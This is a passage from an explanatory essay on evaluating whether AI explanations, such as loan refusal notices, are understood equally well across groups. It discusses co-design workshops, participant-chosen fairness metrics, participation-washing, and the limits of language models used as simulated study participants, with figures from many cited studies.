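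The written descriptions show why a test would have been useful. The description of the simplified LIME chart states that a higher bar means more influence but names no features. The description of the detailed version names two, road occupancy and speed, and gives a score for each. A listener might find the simplified description easier but still not learn from it what had influenced the prediction, unless the screen reader also read out the chart's values. The researchers could have checked by asking which of the two features mattered more.

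People can prefer an explanation they misread. Schmude and colleagues describe a study by Szymanski and colleagues in which people without technical training preferred a visual explanation to a written one but had difficulty interpreting it correctly. Szymanski and colleagues then designed a format that combined the two. A co-design team could likewise keep the format participants like and add whatever they need to read it correctly.

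The problem may also affect loan explanations. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), participants understood counterfactual explanations less well than feature-based ones, yet six participants called the counterfactuals helpful and easy to read. A lender whose workshop included only those six might have chosen the format that people understood less well.

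In *A Co-design Study for Multi-Stakeholder Job Recommender System Explanations*, Schellingerhout, Barile and Tintarev (2023) showed two job candidates, two recruiters and two company representatives explanations of why a candidate matched a vacancy, and asked them about both the content and their preferences. Each person had three separate interviews, about a network diagram, a text and a bar chart. Candidates preferred short texts that let them judge a match quickly. Recruiters wanted longer texts that gave them arguments to use with both sides, and company representatives preferred the diagram. These preferences make sense for each group's role, but with only two people per group, they could also be personal tastes.

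Approval has similar limits to preference. At the last Geneva workshop, participants rated 151 proposals for making clinical AI more transparent as satisfactory, in need of rework or unacceptable. They accepted 79 as they stood. The hospital learned which proposals people would accept, but not whether patients would understand the information in them.

The Geneva participants' top priority, supported by 84%, was human review of automated decisions. An explanation can include instructions for requesting a review, but better wording cannot make up for the lack of a review. Co-design can show that people want something other than a better explanation, which a comprehension test is unlikely to show.

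*Co-design for Trustworthy AI* (2026) suggests a more demanding way to review drafts. The team developing an explainable tool for predicting diabetes treated its early design as a claim to check against evidence and realistic scenarios. A loan notice might be reviewed against the claim that a first-time borrower can use it to correct an error in her file. Designers would give borrowers a notice with a wrong balance, watch what they did, and revise the notice if they got stuck.

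### Testing with people who took no part

Workshop participants are poor judges of how well the finished explanation works for others, because the workshops have taught them about the system. After the day of discussion in Estonia, one participant said she better understood how OTT supported her and expected to use it more, but her colleagues would get the pop-up without that discussion.

Workshops also involve few people. According to *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026), co-design studies on related topics typically include 10 to 15 participants. A workshop of that size may include nobody with a need that affects one borrower in ten. If someone with that need does attend, they must be willing to raise it, and the others must agree that it matters. A test with more people can reveal needs that the workshops missed.

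Stumpf and colleagues recruited 388 people online to test the interface they developed after the public workshops. The testers spent 20 minutes using it to examine a model based on 1,000 real decisions by an Italian bank. The researchers recorded how people used the interface and asked them to rate the model's fairness and describe any systematic problems. The model rejected foreign applicants more often than citizens, so counting how many testers noticed this would measure how often people using the interface find a known problem.

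The testers were quite different from the people who helped design the interface. Women made up 8 of the 12 workshop participants but only 129 of the 388 testers, and about half of the testers had some programming experience and some familiarity with AI or statistics. The interface was meant for people without such expertise, so the results for the other half would be more relevant.

Six loan officers and six data scientists took part in the workshops for a second version of the interface, and eight loan officers and nine data scientists tried it in individual sessions. These 17 participants, all with at least a master's degree, completed ten tasks and rated how well the interface helped them assess fairness. That sample is large enough to find confusing buttons but too small to measure a difference between the two professions.

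Even a small project can take several months, but Stumpf and colleagues advise against skipping the wider test to save time, since the design may suit only the few people who helped create it. They also warn that a method based on users' ideas can build in users' biases. For example, the designers of a loan notice could give borrowers the short list of reasons they ask for, but the order of the reasons would have to come from the model, not from what borrowers expect.

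### Whether co-designed explanations work better

To show that co-design makes explanations work more equally, researchers would have to test whether the gap in understanding between groups is smaller with a co-designed explanation than with a standard one. None of the projects described here did this. CoFAIR's wider tests had no standard interface for comparison, and the Estonian prototypes remained on paper. Bjelogrlic and colleagues say that randomised trials of their solutions should come later. The case for using co-design to reduce unequal understanding therefore rests on its ability to uncover needs and problems, not on measured results.

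Two experiments come close to testing co-design. Hamid and colleagues randomly assigned sessions to an old or a revised version of an explanation, but an AI team had made the revisions using GenderMag's fictional users instead of real ones. Schmude and colleagues describe a study in which Bertrand and colleagues interviewed experts and users about a financial robo-adviser, developed explanations from what they learned, and tested them in a large survey. The SHAP explanations did not improve understanding or help people decide when to trust the advice. The interviewees had not designed those explanations, so the study did not test co-design, but it does show that asking people what they need does not guarantee an explanation that helps them.

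*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) provides a model for the missing experiment. The researchers randomly assigned people to receive no explanation, feature importance scores, a counterfactual with a single value, or a counterfactual with a range of values. Only the counterfactual with a range improved both understanding and trust compared with no explanation. For the loan notice, this would mean giving the range of balances that would have led to approval instead of only $14,000. The researchers left differences between individuals to future studies.

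A lender could test a co-designed notice in the same way, with random assignment within group A and group B. The test should also include a third notice that a professional writer has had the same amount of time to improve. Otherwise, a better result might reflect the months of extra work rather than the borrowers' involvement. Testing three notices in two groups requires six cells, or about 1,900 people at the earlier figure of 313 per cell.

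Such an experiment would evaluate one notice, not co-design in general, because another workshop with different borrowers might produce a better or worse one. To evaluate co-design, researchers would need to run several independent workshops and test the notice from each.

The result might not apply to other decisions either, so a notice that works for mortgages could fail for credit cards. Schmude and colleagues report that Cheng and colleagues found interactive explanations improved people's understanding of a model for student admissions. Bove and colleagues found the opposite effect with interactive explanations for car insurance, and suggested that the change of subject might be the reason.

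Bjelogrlic and colleagues propose reusing the process instead of the design. Another hospital would hold its own open first workshop and plan the rest around the concerns that emerged. This avoids imposing Geneva's priorities on other hospitals, but it means repeating most of the work. A lender with a successful mortgage notice could first try something that takes less work, adapting the notice for credit cards and repeating the comprehension test with both groups. If either group did badly, participants in the next workshop could discuss the specific answers it got wrong.

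## Letting affected people set the criteria of the evaluation

Even when borrowers help design a notice, the lender may still decide how to judge it. Someone has to choose which groups to compare, what to measure and how large a gap to tolerate, and these choices can determine the result. If 80% of group A and 60% of group B understand a notice, it passes if the largest gap allowed is 25 points and fails if it is 10. In some projects, researchers have let affected people make these choices.

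Most work on letting affected people set the criteria concerns the fairness of a model's decisions, not its explanations. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026), in *I think this is fair*, distinguish outcome fairness (who gets what), procedural fairness (how the system reaches its decisions) and interactional fairness, which includes whether people understand the information they receive and feel respected. Whether explanations work equally well for everyone is mainly a question of interactional fairness, which they describe as relatively hard to measure. In their own study, which was about outcome fairness, 26 people without AI expertise assessed a credit-rating model and wanted to check for unfairness on many more characteristics than the law protects.

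### Choosing fairness metrics in EARN Fairness

The same research group had already tried to get people to agree on a metric. In *EARN Fairness*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) gave 18 people with no background in AI a model that rated applicants' credit as good or bad. EARN stands for explain, ask, review and negotiate, the four stages of the process.

In a one-hour individual session, a dashboard explained eight fairness metrics with short definitions, bar charts and the records of individual applicants. The researchers then asked each person for their three favourite metrics, the amount of unfairness they would tolerate and their reasons. These were the first choices:

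| Metric | What it requires of a lender | First choices |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional statistical parity | Equal approval rates among people who are alike in a relevant respect, such as employment | 7 |
| Counterfactual fairness | The same decision if only the applicant's age, sex or foreign-worker status changes | 6 |
| Consistency | The same decision for the most similar applicants | 5 |
| Equal opportunity | Equal approval rates among people whose credit is actually good | 1 |
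| Equalized odds | Equal approval rates among people with good credit, and also among those with bad credit | 1 |
| Demographic parity | Equal approval rates overall | 0 |

The total is 20 because two people ranked counterfactual fairness and consistency equally. Nobody chose demographic parity first, although it is the metric that AI researchers use most.

On average, participants would accept a gap of 9.3 percentage points between groups, but their individual limits ranged from 0 to 30. Luo and colleagues describe the average as stricter than the law generally requires. Whether it is stricter depends on the approval rate, because the US rule they cite requires the lower rate to be at least 80% of the higher one. If a lender's higher rate is 70%, the rule allows a gap of 14 points. If the higher rate is 30%, the rule allows only 6 points, which is stricter than the participants' average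 limit.

For the review and negotiation stages, the researchers formed three teams of six and put people with similar preferences in different teams. One person didn't attend. Each team had an hour to go over the definitions again and agree unanimously on a metric.

Team 1 narrowed the options by majority vote and then discussed the last two. Members of team 2 took turns defending their choices, but nobody changed their mind, and a vote failed because the team would accept only a unanimous result. A few members dominated team 3's debate. All three teams eventually combined metrics. Teams 1 and 2 put conditional statistical parity first and added a check on individual cases, which team 1 would use when someone complained. Team 3 put counterfactual fairness first and conditional statistical parity second.

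This shows that people without technical training can agree in an hour, but the task made agreement easier than it would be in practice. A team could satisfy everyone by adding another metric, and no lender had to pay for the extra checks or fix a model that failed them. The teams also agreed only on metrics. Agreeing on the largest acceptable gap would probably have been harder, because the participants' own limits were so far apart.

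### Criteria that people write themselves

People choosing from eight metrics can't express an idea of fairness that none of the metrics captures. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) therefore asked another 18 people to write their own fairness criteria for a credit-rating model. Twelve of them had been approved for a loan before.

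Sessions lasted about 95 minutes. Participants first said in their own words what fairness meant to them. A researcher then showed them cards explaining the eight existing metrics, as examples of how to turn an idea into a number. Participants built their criteria in a software prototype. If the prototype couldn't express a criterion, they described it aloud or on paper. They also set a limit for each criterion, usually between 0% and 20%, and saw whether the model met it.

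They produced 47 criteria:

- 18 were rules about how the model may use information. Ten of these excluded certain features altogether, such as sex or whether the applicant has a telephone. The other eight set more complex rules, for example that credit history must count for more than anything else.
- 15 applied one existing metric, but only two of these concerned age or sex. One participant wanted unskilled workers with good credit to have the same chance of approval as everyone else with good credit.
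- Eight required the model to satisfy two or three existing metrics at once.
- Six were new measures of outcomes, although some were close to existing ones. Three participants independently arrived at the false negative rate, the share of people with good credit whom the model rates as bad.

The emphasis on procedure is the most useful finding for explanations. An applicant who believes that a lender should ignore her sex can check whether it does only if the lender describes its model accurately. But a rule against using sex doesn't stop the model from using other variables that correlate with it. Someone has to explain this to participants before they settle on a criterion, and that person will have some influence over their choice.

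At the end, participants averaged 88.9 out of 100 on ten multiple-choice questions about fairness. This suggests that people can learn the concepts with help from a researcher. It doesn't show how much they learned, because there was no test beforehand and people can guess on multiple-choice questions.

### Kiva's indicators of justice

Kiva is a US non-profit whose website lets individuals lend small sums, usually $25, to borrowers around the world. *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* describes three workshops in which nine Kiva employees discussed how to judge whether its loan recommendations are fair. The researchers organised the results using organisational justice theory, which covers how people are treated as well as how decisions are made and who benefits. The last column below adapts the indicators to a refusal notice:

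| Type of justice | Indicators from the workshops | Possible equivalent for the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Interactional | Depth and quality of the information; how photographs portray borrowers | Share of each group who understand the notice and find it respectful |
| Procedural | Share of users who search for loans themselves instead of relying on recommendations | Share of each group who know how to ask for a human review |
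| Distributive | Which borrowers get funding; how fair people think the results are | Share of each group who get an error corrected |

For interactional justice, Kiva employees wanted lenders to understand borrowers' circumstances, but too much information overwhelmed people. Kiva settled on a page that shows a short summary and expands on request, though one employee said many visitors never expand it. An indicator for explanations that counted only how much information was available would not show whether people opened it or were overwhelmed by it.

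Each workshop chose three key indicators, but participants couldn't say how to combine them into an overall judgement. One of the most popular was the share of visitors who go on to lend. Employees reasonably argued that more lenders means more funded borrowers, but the indicator also measures Kiva's success as an organisation. Borrowers might have chosen something else, such as how long they wait for the money. No borrowers or lenders took part. The researchers relied on employees to represent both groups' concerns, citing privacy rules and the difficulty of reaching borrowers in many countries and languages.

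### Whether participants understand the criteria

Asking people to choose a metric assumes that they know what it measures. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, tested this assumption with 35 human resources staff and 35 job seekers recruited online. Participants used a dashboard called FairAware to examine a system that suggests job vacancies. The researchers had invented the 10,000 candidates and built in biases, so they knew the right answers.

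Of the 70 participants, 42 correctly named the group that was worst off on a characteristic of their choice. Fourteen gave unclear answers, typically "gender" instead of "women", and 14 were wrong. Participants did worse on a test of how the dashboard and its four metrics worked, with a median score of 39.6% before the tasks and 43.2% afterwards. Those who understood more were no better at finding the worst-off group, probably because the dashboard displayed the groups with the lowest scores, so participants could read off the answer without knowing what the scores meant.

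Participants were also poor judges of their own understanding. Their ratings of how well they understood the tool correlated only weakly with their test scores (0.26), and more strongly with how familiar they already felt with fairness metrics (0.51).

The gap between 43.2% here and 88.9% in the study of participant-written criteria doesn't mean that one group understood twice as much as the other, because FairAware's users worked alone online, spent about 17 minutes on the tasks and had to answer six of the nine questions in their own words. Still, the comparison suggests that a lender shouldn't expect a short online exercise to work as well as a long session with a researcher.

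Verheyden and colleagues worry that confident people with mistaken ideas could sway a group, and suggest giving more weight to participants who pass a short test. Their own example of a misunderstanding shows how easily such mistakes happen. They describe someone who thinks that a high impact ratio in FairAware means the algorithm is fair, but that person is right by their definition. The ratio divides a group's rate of job suggestions by that of the best-treated group, so 1 means equality and values below 0.8 are a warning sign.

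Weighting votes by test scores would also be a poor fit for an evaluation of unequal understanding, because the people whom explanations serve worst would lose influence over how to judge them. Suppose a panel has 50 people from each of two groups, and only those who pass the test can vote. If 80% of group A and 60% of group B pass, group B's share of the votes falls from 50% to 43%. It would be better to use the test to find out what needs explaining again before anyone votes.

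### Deciding alone or in a group

*Better Together?* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024) examined how people use explanations to make a collective decision. Forty-three people, 12 working alone and 31 in eight groups, received printed explanations of Austria's job-seeker algorithm. They could request up to 36 sheets, each answering one question about the system, such as who operates it. They then completed four tasks about a fictional job-seeker, including working out whether he could appeal, and decided whether the employment agency should introduce the system.

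People working alone got about 3.2 of the four tasks right on average, compared with 2.2 for members of groups. They tended to read more of the sheets and often calculated the job-seeker's score, whereas every group estimated it. But they also had 20 minutes for the tasks instead of 15, and 11 of the 12 had university degrees, compared with about half of the group members. And in one group of job trainers and their colleagues, who knew and trusted each other, all five members got everything right.

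The two groups made up mainly of job-seekers had the most trouble, averaging 1.5 correct tasks. One member gave up on a question, saying "I'm too stupid for that", and another felt that the others had already said everything. The algorithm would have affected these people most, so a lender that relied on group discussion alone could hear less from the borrowers it most needed to consult.

Discussion changed minds in both good and doubtful ways. In one group, a member who had supported the system read the sheets on how it weighted different characteristics and pointed out that it favoured men and counted care duties only for women. Three of the four members then moved from yes to no. In a group of retired people, three of four opposed the system at first, but all four ended up voting for it. One said this was only to reach a group decision, and another was still leaning towards no. Both also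 chose yes in a private ballot afterwards, so they may have been more persuaded than their remarks suggest. Schmude and colleagues saw signs of groupthink, in which people value harmony over scrutiny, but hesitated to call it that.

Individual work seems better for mastering details, and discussion seems better for hearing about other people's circumstances. Several people who worked alone missed having others to talk to. A panel of borrowers could combine the two by writing down their criteria privately, discussing them and then voting privately. First-time borrowers could also meet separately before joining a mixed group, so that more confident members don't set the agenda.

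### Turning a complaint into a test

Suppose a borrower on the panel says about her refusal notice, "I could not tell whom to call." This isn't yet a criterion, because it could mean several things. The panel and an evaluator could turn it into one as follows:

1. Find out what went wrong. The notice may have had no phone number, or several with no indication of which to use. If she called the right number and nobody answered, the problem is the lender's service, and a test of the notice won't detect it.
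2. Write a task, such as a narrower version of the earlier question about a wrong balance: "Whom would you contact to correct it?" The answer is correct if the reader finds the right office and number within two minutes.
3. Choose the groups. The panel might compare first-time borrowers with experienced ones.
4. Set the limits. The panel might require at least 90% of each group to succeed, with first-time borrowers no more than 5 points behind.
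5. Decide what the lender must do if the notice fails.

The people who chose criteria for credit decisions looked beyond legally protected groups, and this approach also suits explanations. A panel might be more concerned about differences between native and second-language readers of English than about differences between men and women.

The metrics are harder to apply to explanations. Conditional statistical parity was the most popular first choice in the EARN study because it compares people who are alike in relevant respects. Employment can justify treating loan applications differently, but little schooling doesn't justify giving someone a notice they can't understand. Comparing only readers with the same schooling could therefore hide the gap the panel wanted to find.

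A limit on a gap in understanding is also harder to check than a limit on a gap in a model's decisions. An auditor can calculate the decision gap exactly for the cases in a dataset, but has to estimate the gap in understanding from a sample of readers. If 93% of 200 experienced borrowers and 91% of 200 first-time borrowers complete the task, the observed gap is 2 points, but the 95% confidence interval extends to about 7, so the evaluator can't conclude that the gap is within the panel's limit of 5. If the true rate were 92% in both groups, the evaluator would need about 460 people per group for an 80% chance of showing this. No sample could confirm a limit of zero, which two people chose in the EARN study. The panel therefore needs to know how large a sample each limit would require before choosing one.

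### From consultation to control

Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, describe four degrees of participation. Applied to the evaluation of the notice, they might look like this:

| Degree | What borrowers do |
|---|---|
| Consult | Rank a list of possible criteria |
| Include | Discuss the lender's proposed criteria and limits |
| Collaborate | Write criteria together with the evaluator |
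| Own | Decide how the evaluation will work and what follows from the result |

On this scale, EARN moved from consultation to inclusion, and the participants who wrote their own criteria collaborated with the researchers. No participants in either study owned the process, because the researchers chose the model, the data and the task.

Delgado and colleagues analysed 80 published projects that used participatory methods to design AI. Only eight let participants influence the model itself, such as its features or decision thresholds. Project leaders chose the participants in 74 projects, and only 18 projects involved the same people more than once. No project let participants rule out the use of AI, partly because the researchers searched for projects that designed AI systems. Similarly, a lender might let a panel discuss the wording of the notice but not whether a person should make the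 decision instead of the AI.

Critics argue that such exercises can make matters worse by giving approval to decisions an organisation has already made. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) discusses this as "participation-washing". It draws on Sherry Arnstein, who argued in 1969 that participation without a transfer of power lets those in charge claim to have considered everyone while only some benefit. It also points to British colonial rule in Africa, which used local chiefs to make its authority look legitimate. A lender could do something similar on a small scale by choosing a test it knows the notice will pass, inviting ten borrowers to debate whether the limit should be 5 or 10 points, and advertising the notice as "approved by borrowers".

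Even a sincere lender may hear from an unrepresentative group of borrowers. Birhane and colleagues note that invitations to take part usually miss the worst-off, including people with low literacy or little free time. A panel of ten is also too small to show how many borrowers share its concerns, so the lender would still need a larger survey.

Some practitioners reply that limited participation is better than none. One of the 12 whom Delgado and colleagues interviewed admitted, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", but argued that even this helped. That is plausible if the two hours change the evaluation. Otherwise, they take up borrowers' time and give the lender a defence against criticism.

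### Payment, vetoes and binding commitments

The simplest remedy is to pay participants. Those in the EARN study received a £20 voucher for two hours, and those in the Austrian study received €20 or €30. Payment makes it easier for people who would otherwise lose wages to take part, but it gives them no influence over the result. Neither study compared paid with unpaid participants, so they don't show whether payment brings in different people or leads to different criteria.

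A veto gives participants real power, and Birhane and colleagues describe communities that have used something like one. In 2018, Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in ten days. They kept the recordings from companies and insisted that any technology built with them must primarily benefit Māori people. In Masakhane, a network of more than 400 people working on translation for African languages, participants voted on meeting agendas and could veto or object to proposals. These examples show that communities can keep control of a project, but both had something others needed, which was their language and the work of documenting it. Refused borrowers have no comparable leverage, so a lender or regulator would have to grant them a veto. Communities can also lose control later, and Birhane and colleagues warn that companies could still profit from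 Masakhane's shared data without benefiting the speakers.

Under a binding commitment, the lender would publish the panel's tasks, groups and limits before testing the notice, and promise to revise the notice by a set date if it failed. Publishing the criteria first would prevent the lender from adjusting them to fit the results. None of the credit-rating studies tested such a promise, because the models were built for research and no lender had to act on what participants chose. Kiva's researchers plan to turn the indicators into a dashboard for employees, which would inform decisions but not bind anyone.

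Some requirements shouldn't depend on a panel. Birhane and colleagues argue that participation organised by private companies can't replace democratic institutions. If the law gives every applicant the right to an explanation she can understand, a panel can help decide how to test whether people understand their explanations, but it can't waive the right for other applicants.

They also caution that many benefits of participation, such as a sense of empowerment, are gradual and hard to measure. The effect on notices is easier to study. A regulator could randomly assign some lenders to let a panel set binding criteria and others to set their own. An independent evaluator would then give borrowers from the same groups the same comprehension test for every lender's notice. The test would have to include questions that neither the panels nor the lenders had seen. Otherwise, borrowers might do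 well only on the questions that the notice's writers had prepared for.

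## Simulated participants as a substitute for real ones

Some groups of readers are hard to recruit, so researchers have proposed asking a language model to play them. For the loan notice, the prompt might describe a 58-year-old who left school at 16 and speaks English as a second language. The evaluator gives the model the notice, asks it to answer in that role what balance would have led to approval, and scores the answer as if a person had given it. The evaluator then repeats the process with thousands of other profiles.

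Simulated participants are most attractive for studying small groups, such as blind readers, because comparing how much two groups gain from explanations can take more than a thousand people. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, describe proposals to use simulations for such hard-to-reach populations. *ConSim* (2025) tests explanations on simulated users but makes a more cautious claim, that the results are an approximation that can justify a later study with people.

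### Predicting which explanation works best

Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, tested 14 models on adaptations of five published studies of explanations. They compared rankings instead of scores, because a simulation can get the scores wrong and still put the explanations in the right order. Let μ be the average human score for an explanation and ε the simulation's error. The order of explanations i and j is certain to be right if:

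|ε_i − ε_j| < |μ_i − μ_j|

A simulation that scores every explanation 20 points too high still ranks them correctly. If its error varies between explanations, though, it can misrank those with similar scores. In one of the five studies, people learned to make predictions about blood alcohol and were right 63.6% of the time after counterfactual explanations, 61.4% after causal ones and 59.0% in the control condition. A simulation could get this order wrong if its errors for these conditions differed by more than about two points.

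The models' rankings tended to agree with people's, but not always clearly. In a study where healthcare professionals used explanations to improve a model, 12 of the 14 simulations leaned towards the human ranking, but only five did so by more than chance could explain.

*The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) compared how 14 models and 216 people rated explanations of film recommendations. Of the five kinds of explanation, both groups gave the lowest ratings to the kind based only on the recommender's actual reason, which averaged 3.1 out of 5 from people and 2.6 from the models. People most liked the explanations written by a model that was told neither the viewer's tastes nor the recommender's reasons, and so had to invent them. Simulated ratings, like real ones, can therefore favour a convincing explanation that is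 false.

The models and the human participants both gave higher ratings to texts that were harder to read, and the correlation was stronger for the models (−0.53 with reading ease, compared with −0.31 for people). A lender that let models choose its notice might pick one that suits weaker readers poorly. The study can't show whether models could have predicted those readers' ratings, because the models were not asked to play particular groups and all the human participants had at least a high-school education.

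In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries talked to four chatbots and ranked them. GPT-4o then played each person, using their demographic details and their own descriptions of their values. The simulated and real results for the four chatbots correlated at 0.98 or higher. But when GPT-4o held its own conversations with the chatbots, it picked the person's favourite only 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When it read the person's real conversations, it was right 40% of the time. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time.

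The order in which the chatbots appeared strongly affected the simulated rankings. In its own conversations, GPT-4o ranked the first chatbot best in 45% of trials and the last chatbot best in 7%, while people showed only a slight preference for the last. Because Kirk and colleagues had randomised the order, this bias largely cancelled out in the overall ranking, though it distorted individual judgements. They also note that prompting GPT-4o with a profile is a relatively naive method, and that researchers have since developed more advanced ones.

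### Why a gap between groups is harder to predict

Groups fall between these two levels. Random errors about individuals cancel out in a group's average, but an error that affects most of the group does not. If the simulated score is too high by e_A for group A and by e_B for group B, then:

simulated gap = real gap + (e_A − e_B)

Suppose 80% of group A and 60% of group B understand the notice, but the simulation gives 82% and 79%. With 900 applicants in group A and 100 in group B, the simulated overall figure is 81.7%, which is close to the true 78%. But the simulated gap between the groups is 3 points instead of 20. Comparing how much each group gains from a new notice is even harder, because it requires a simulated figure for each group under each notice, and all four can be wrong.

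Errors like these are likely if the model interprets the notice more accurately than the person it is simulating would. It can interpret "excessive obligations in relation to income" correctly whatever the profile, so it has to predict how someone else would misread the phrase. It may also be able to answer without the explanation, which *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes as simulators bypassing explanations. Kenny and colleagues replaced the blood-alcohol data with invented data and unlabelled features because the real formula was probably in the models' training data.

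Simulations can also create differences between groups that don't appear among real participants. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies* (2026) compared two models with people who rated how stimulating they found videos. Both models gave higher ratings when playing younger people, although real ratings didn't differ significantly by age. Real women gave higher ratings than men, and both models understated that difference. The real gap between groups may therefore be smaller or larger than the simulated one.

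Hullman and colleagues report a similar weakness in a much larger test by Cui and colleagues, who simulated 156 published experiments. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but the replication rate fell from 77% to 42% for socially sensitive topics such as race and gender. The models also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant with people.

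### Errors by dialect and country

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, tested whether simulated customers could stand in for real ones. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria asked an AI agent to carry out shopping tasks, such as exchanging a lamp. Each person did four of 18 tasks, which the researchers had sorted into six levels of difficulty by how often simulated customers succeeded. They then calculated the simulation's error for each group:

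Error = Σ w_i |s_i(human) − s_i(simulated)|

Here s_i is the success rate at level i, and w_i is the share of the human attempts at that level. Most groups had about 40 people. The table shows the results for those aged 18 to 34:

| Group | Success with real users | Simulation's error |
|---|---|---|
| US, white speakers of standard English | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| US, Black speakers of AAE | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
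| India | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

Across all ages, the error was 11.7 points for standard English and 20.3 for AAE. The simulated customers succeeded in 50% of attempts, which is almost exactly the 50.6% for white speakers of standard English but about 11 points above the 39.4% for Black speakers of AAE. An evaluator who relied on the simulation would have missed the difficulties of Black AAE speakers.

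The difference in success between the two US groups was statistically significant, but the differences between countries were not. With about 40 people per group, the ranking of India, Kenya and Nigeria by error could easily be due to chance. Some of the error in every group comes from the method. Five simulated runs determined each task's level, so some tasks ended up at 0% or 100% by luck, and even a second set of runs would not have matched the first. This error should affect all groups similarly, so it doesn't explain the gap between dialects.

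These simulated customers had no stated identity. When Seshadri and colleagues gave them typical names and a home city, the error fell by 7.9 points for India, barely changed for Nigeria and rose by 8.6 points for Kenya. Adding a profile can therefore make a simulation less accurate for the group the profile describes.

The reasons for failure differed too. In a sample of failed conversations, the user was at fault in 62% of those with real people and 40% of those with simulated ones. The tasks didn't involve explanations, but if a test of the loan notice with simulated participants showed a similar pattern, it would miss misunderstandings it was meant to find.

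### Misportrayed and flattened groups

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) reports a study of 16 identities defined by race, gender, age and disability, with 3,200 participants. Some participants answered questions as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers then checked which set of answers the models' role-play resembled more.

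When the models answered questions about life with a particular identity as people with impaired vision, their answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to the group's own answers in 18 of 24 comparisons (four models, six measures of similarity). The same was true in 16 of 24 comparisons for non-binary people and 23 of 24 for white people. When GPT-4 gave a visually impaired person's view on immigration, it focused on being unable to see the crowds at the border. Blind people in Sakib and colleagues' interviews described scanning barcodes to check an app's answers, which an outsider might not think of.

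Wang and colleagues attribute this to training text, which rarely identifies its author's group. The phrase "a blind person", for example, often comes from a sighted person writing about blind people. In the second problem, flattening, simulated members of a group resemble one another too closely because training rewards a model for producing the most likely text.

Flattening could badly distort a comprehension test. If 60% of group A and 40% of group B understand a notice, a model that always gave each group's most common answer would produce comprehension rates of 100% and 0%. If the true figures were 80% and 60%, it would produce 100% for both, and the gap would disappear.

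Using names associated with a group instead of labels made the answers somewhat more realistic, and more random sampling made them more varied, but neither solved the problem. The models date from 2023, and Wang and colleagues limit their argument to training that maximises the likelihood of online text. Newer training methods might reduce both problems, but researchers have to test that for each group.

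### Simulated pilots

Simulated participants are most defensible as a way to find faults before a study begins, because they don't need to imitate people accurately to do this. Hazra, Clark and colleagues (2026), in *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS*, argue that a question with four incompatible readings is defective, whether people or models come up with them. Their system has 50 simulated participants answer a draft questionnaire, and a second model searches their written reasoning for misunderstandings. In a pilot of the loan test, some simulated participants might take "account balance" to mean all of an applicant's savings, which would be a reason to reword the question.

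The researchers tried the system on a survey about AI-generated misinformation and rated each criticism from 0 to 3. The average rating was 2.4 for the system, 2.3 for a model that read the survey without simulating anyone, and 1.5 for a pilot with six people. The system found 49 moderate or serious faults that the plain model missed, while the plain model found 11 that the system missed. However, the system used a newer version of Claude to write its criticisms, so simulation may not explain the whole advantage.

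Twelve researchers also tried the system on their own studies. In a survey about women's access to digital finance in Ethiopia, it flagged questions about using a husband's phone, which didn't fit the many respondents who were widowed or had never married. In a question about SIM cards, it also found a fault that the researcher had already discovered in the field.

A simulated pilot that finds nothing is much weaker evidence. Simulated participants might never misread "95% confidence" as a body temperature, as happened in the jaundice interviews. Simulated pilots can also mislead researchers about the design of a study. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026), two methods of learning a user's writing style improved after one simulated round and then levelled off, so the researchers gave real participants 10 texts instead of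 20. Among the 30 people they analysed, only one method improved, and a longer study might have been needed to see whether the other would.

Wardatzky and colleagues suggest using models to shortlist explanations for people to test. If the explanations are meant to work equally well for different groups, this screening could eliminate the one that works best for a particular group before anyone in that group has read it. Adding a few randomly chosen rejected explanations to the human test would show how often that happens.

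### Correcting a simulation with human answers

Researchers often justify using a simulation in one study by showing that it matched people in a similar one. Hullman and colleagues argue that this approach can't support firm conclusions, because even a model that predicts most answers correctly can distort a comparison between groups if its errors are related to group membership. In a demonstration by Egami and colleagues, labels that were 90% accurate produced an estimate biased by about 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

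The alternative is statistical calibration, which combines simulated answers with a smaller set of real ones. One version, prediction-powered inference, estimates a group's average as:

Estimate = H − λ(S_same − S_more)

H is the average for the people tested, S_same is the simulated average for those same people, and S_more is the simulated average for a larger sample from the same population. The weight λ depends on how well the simulation predicts real answers. Suppose 60% of 100 readers in group B understand the notice. The simulation predicts 75% for these readers and 72% for 5,000 others in the group. With λ at 0.5, the estimate is 60 − 0.5 × (75 − 72), or 58.5%. The simulation's 15-point overestimate for the people tested doesn't bias the result because the formula uses only the difference between the two simulated averages.

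Simulated participants have so far only slightly reduced the number of real ones needed. Hullman and colleagues describe a study in which adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones was at most as informative as having 11,275 human decisions. A similar gain in the loan experiment would reduce the number of people needed per cell from 313 to about 278. The evaluator would still have to recruit almost as many people from group B, and the reduction would be smaller for that group if the model predicted the group's answers less well.

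### What a validation for explanations would have to show

To replace readers in a comparison of groups, a simulation would have to predict the difference in their gains from a notice. Agreement on satisfaction ratings or on the best notice overall would not be enough. A validation could include these checks:

1. Real people from both groups answer comprehension questions about several notices, including some that work equally well for both groups and some that don't. The simulation has to reproduce the gaps without inventing any.
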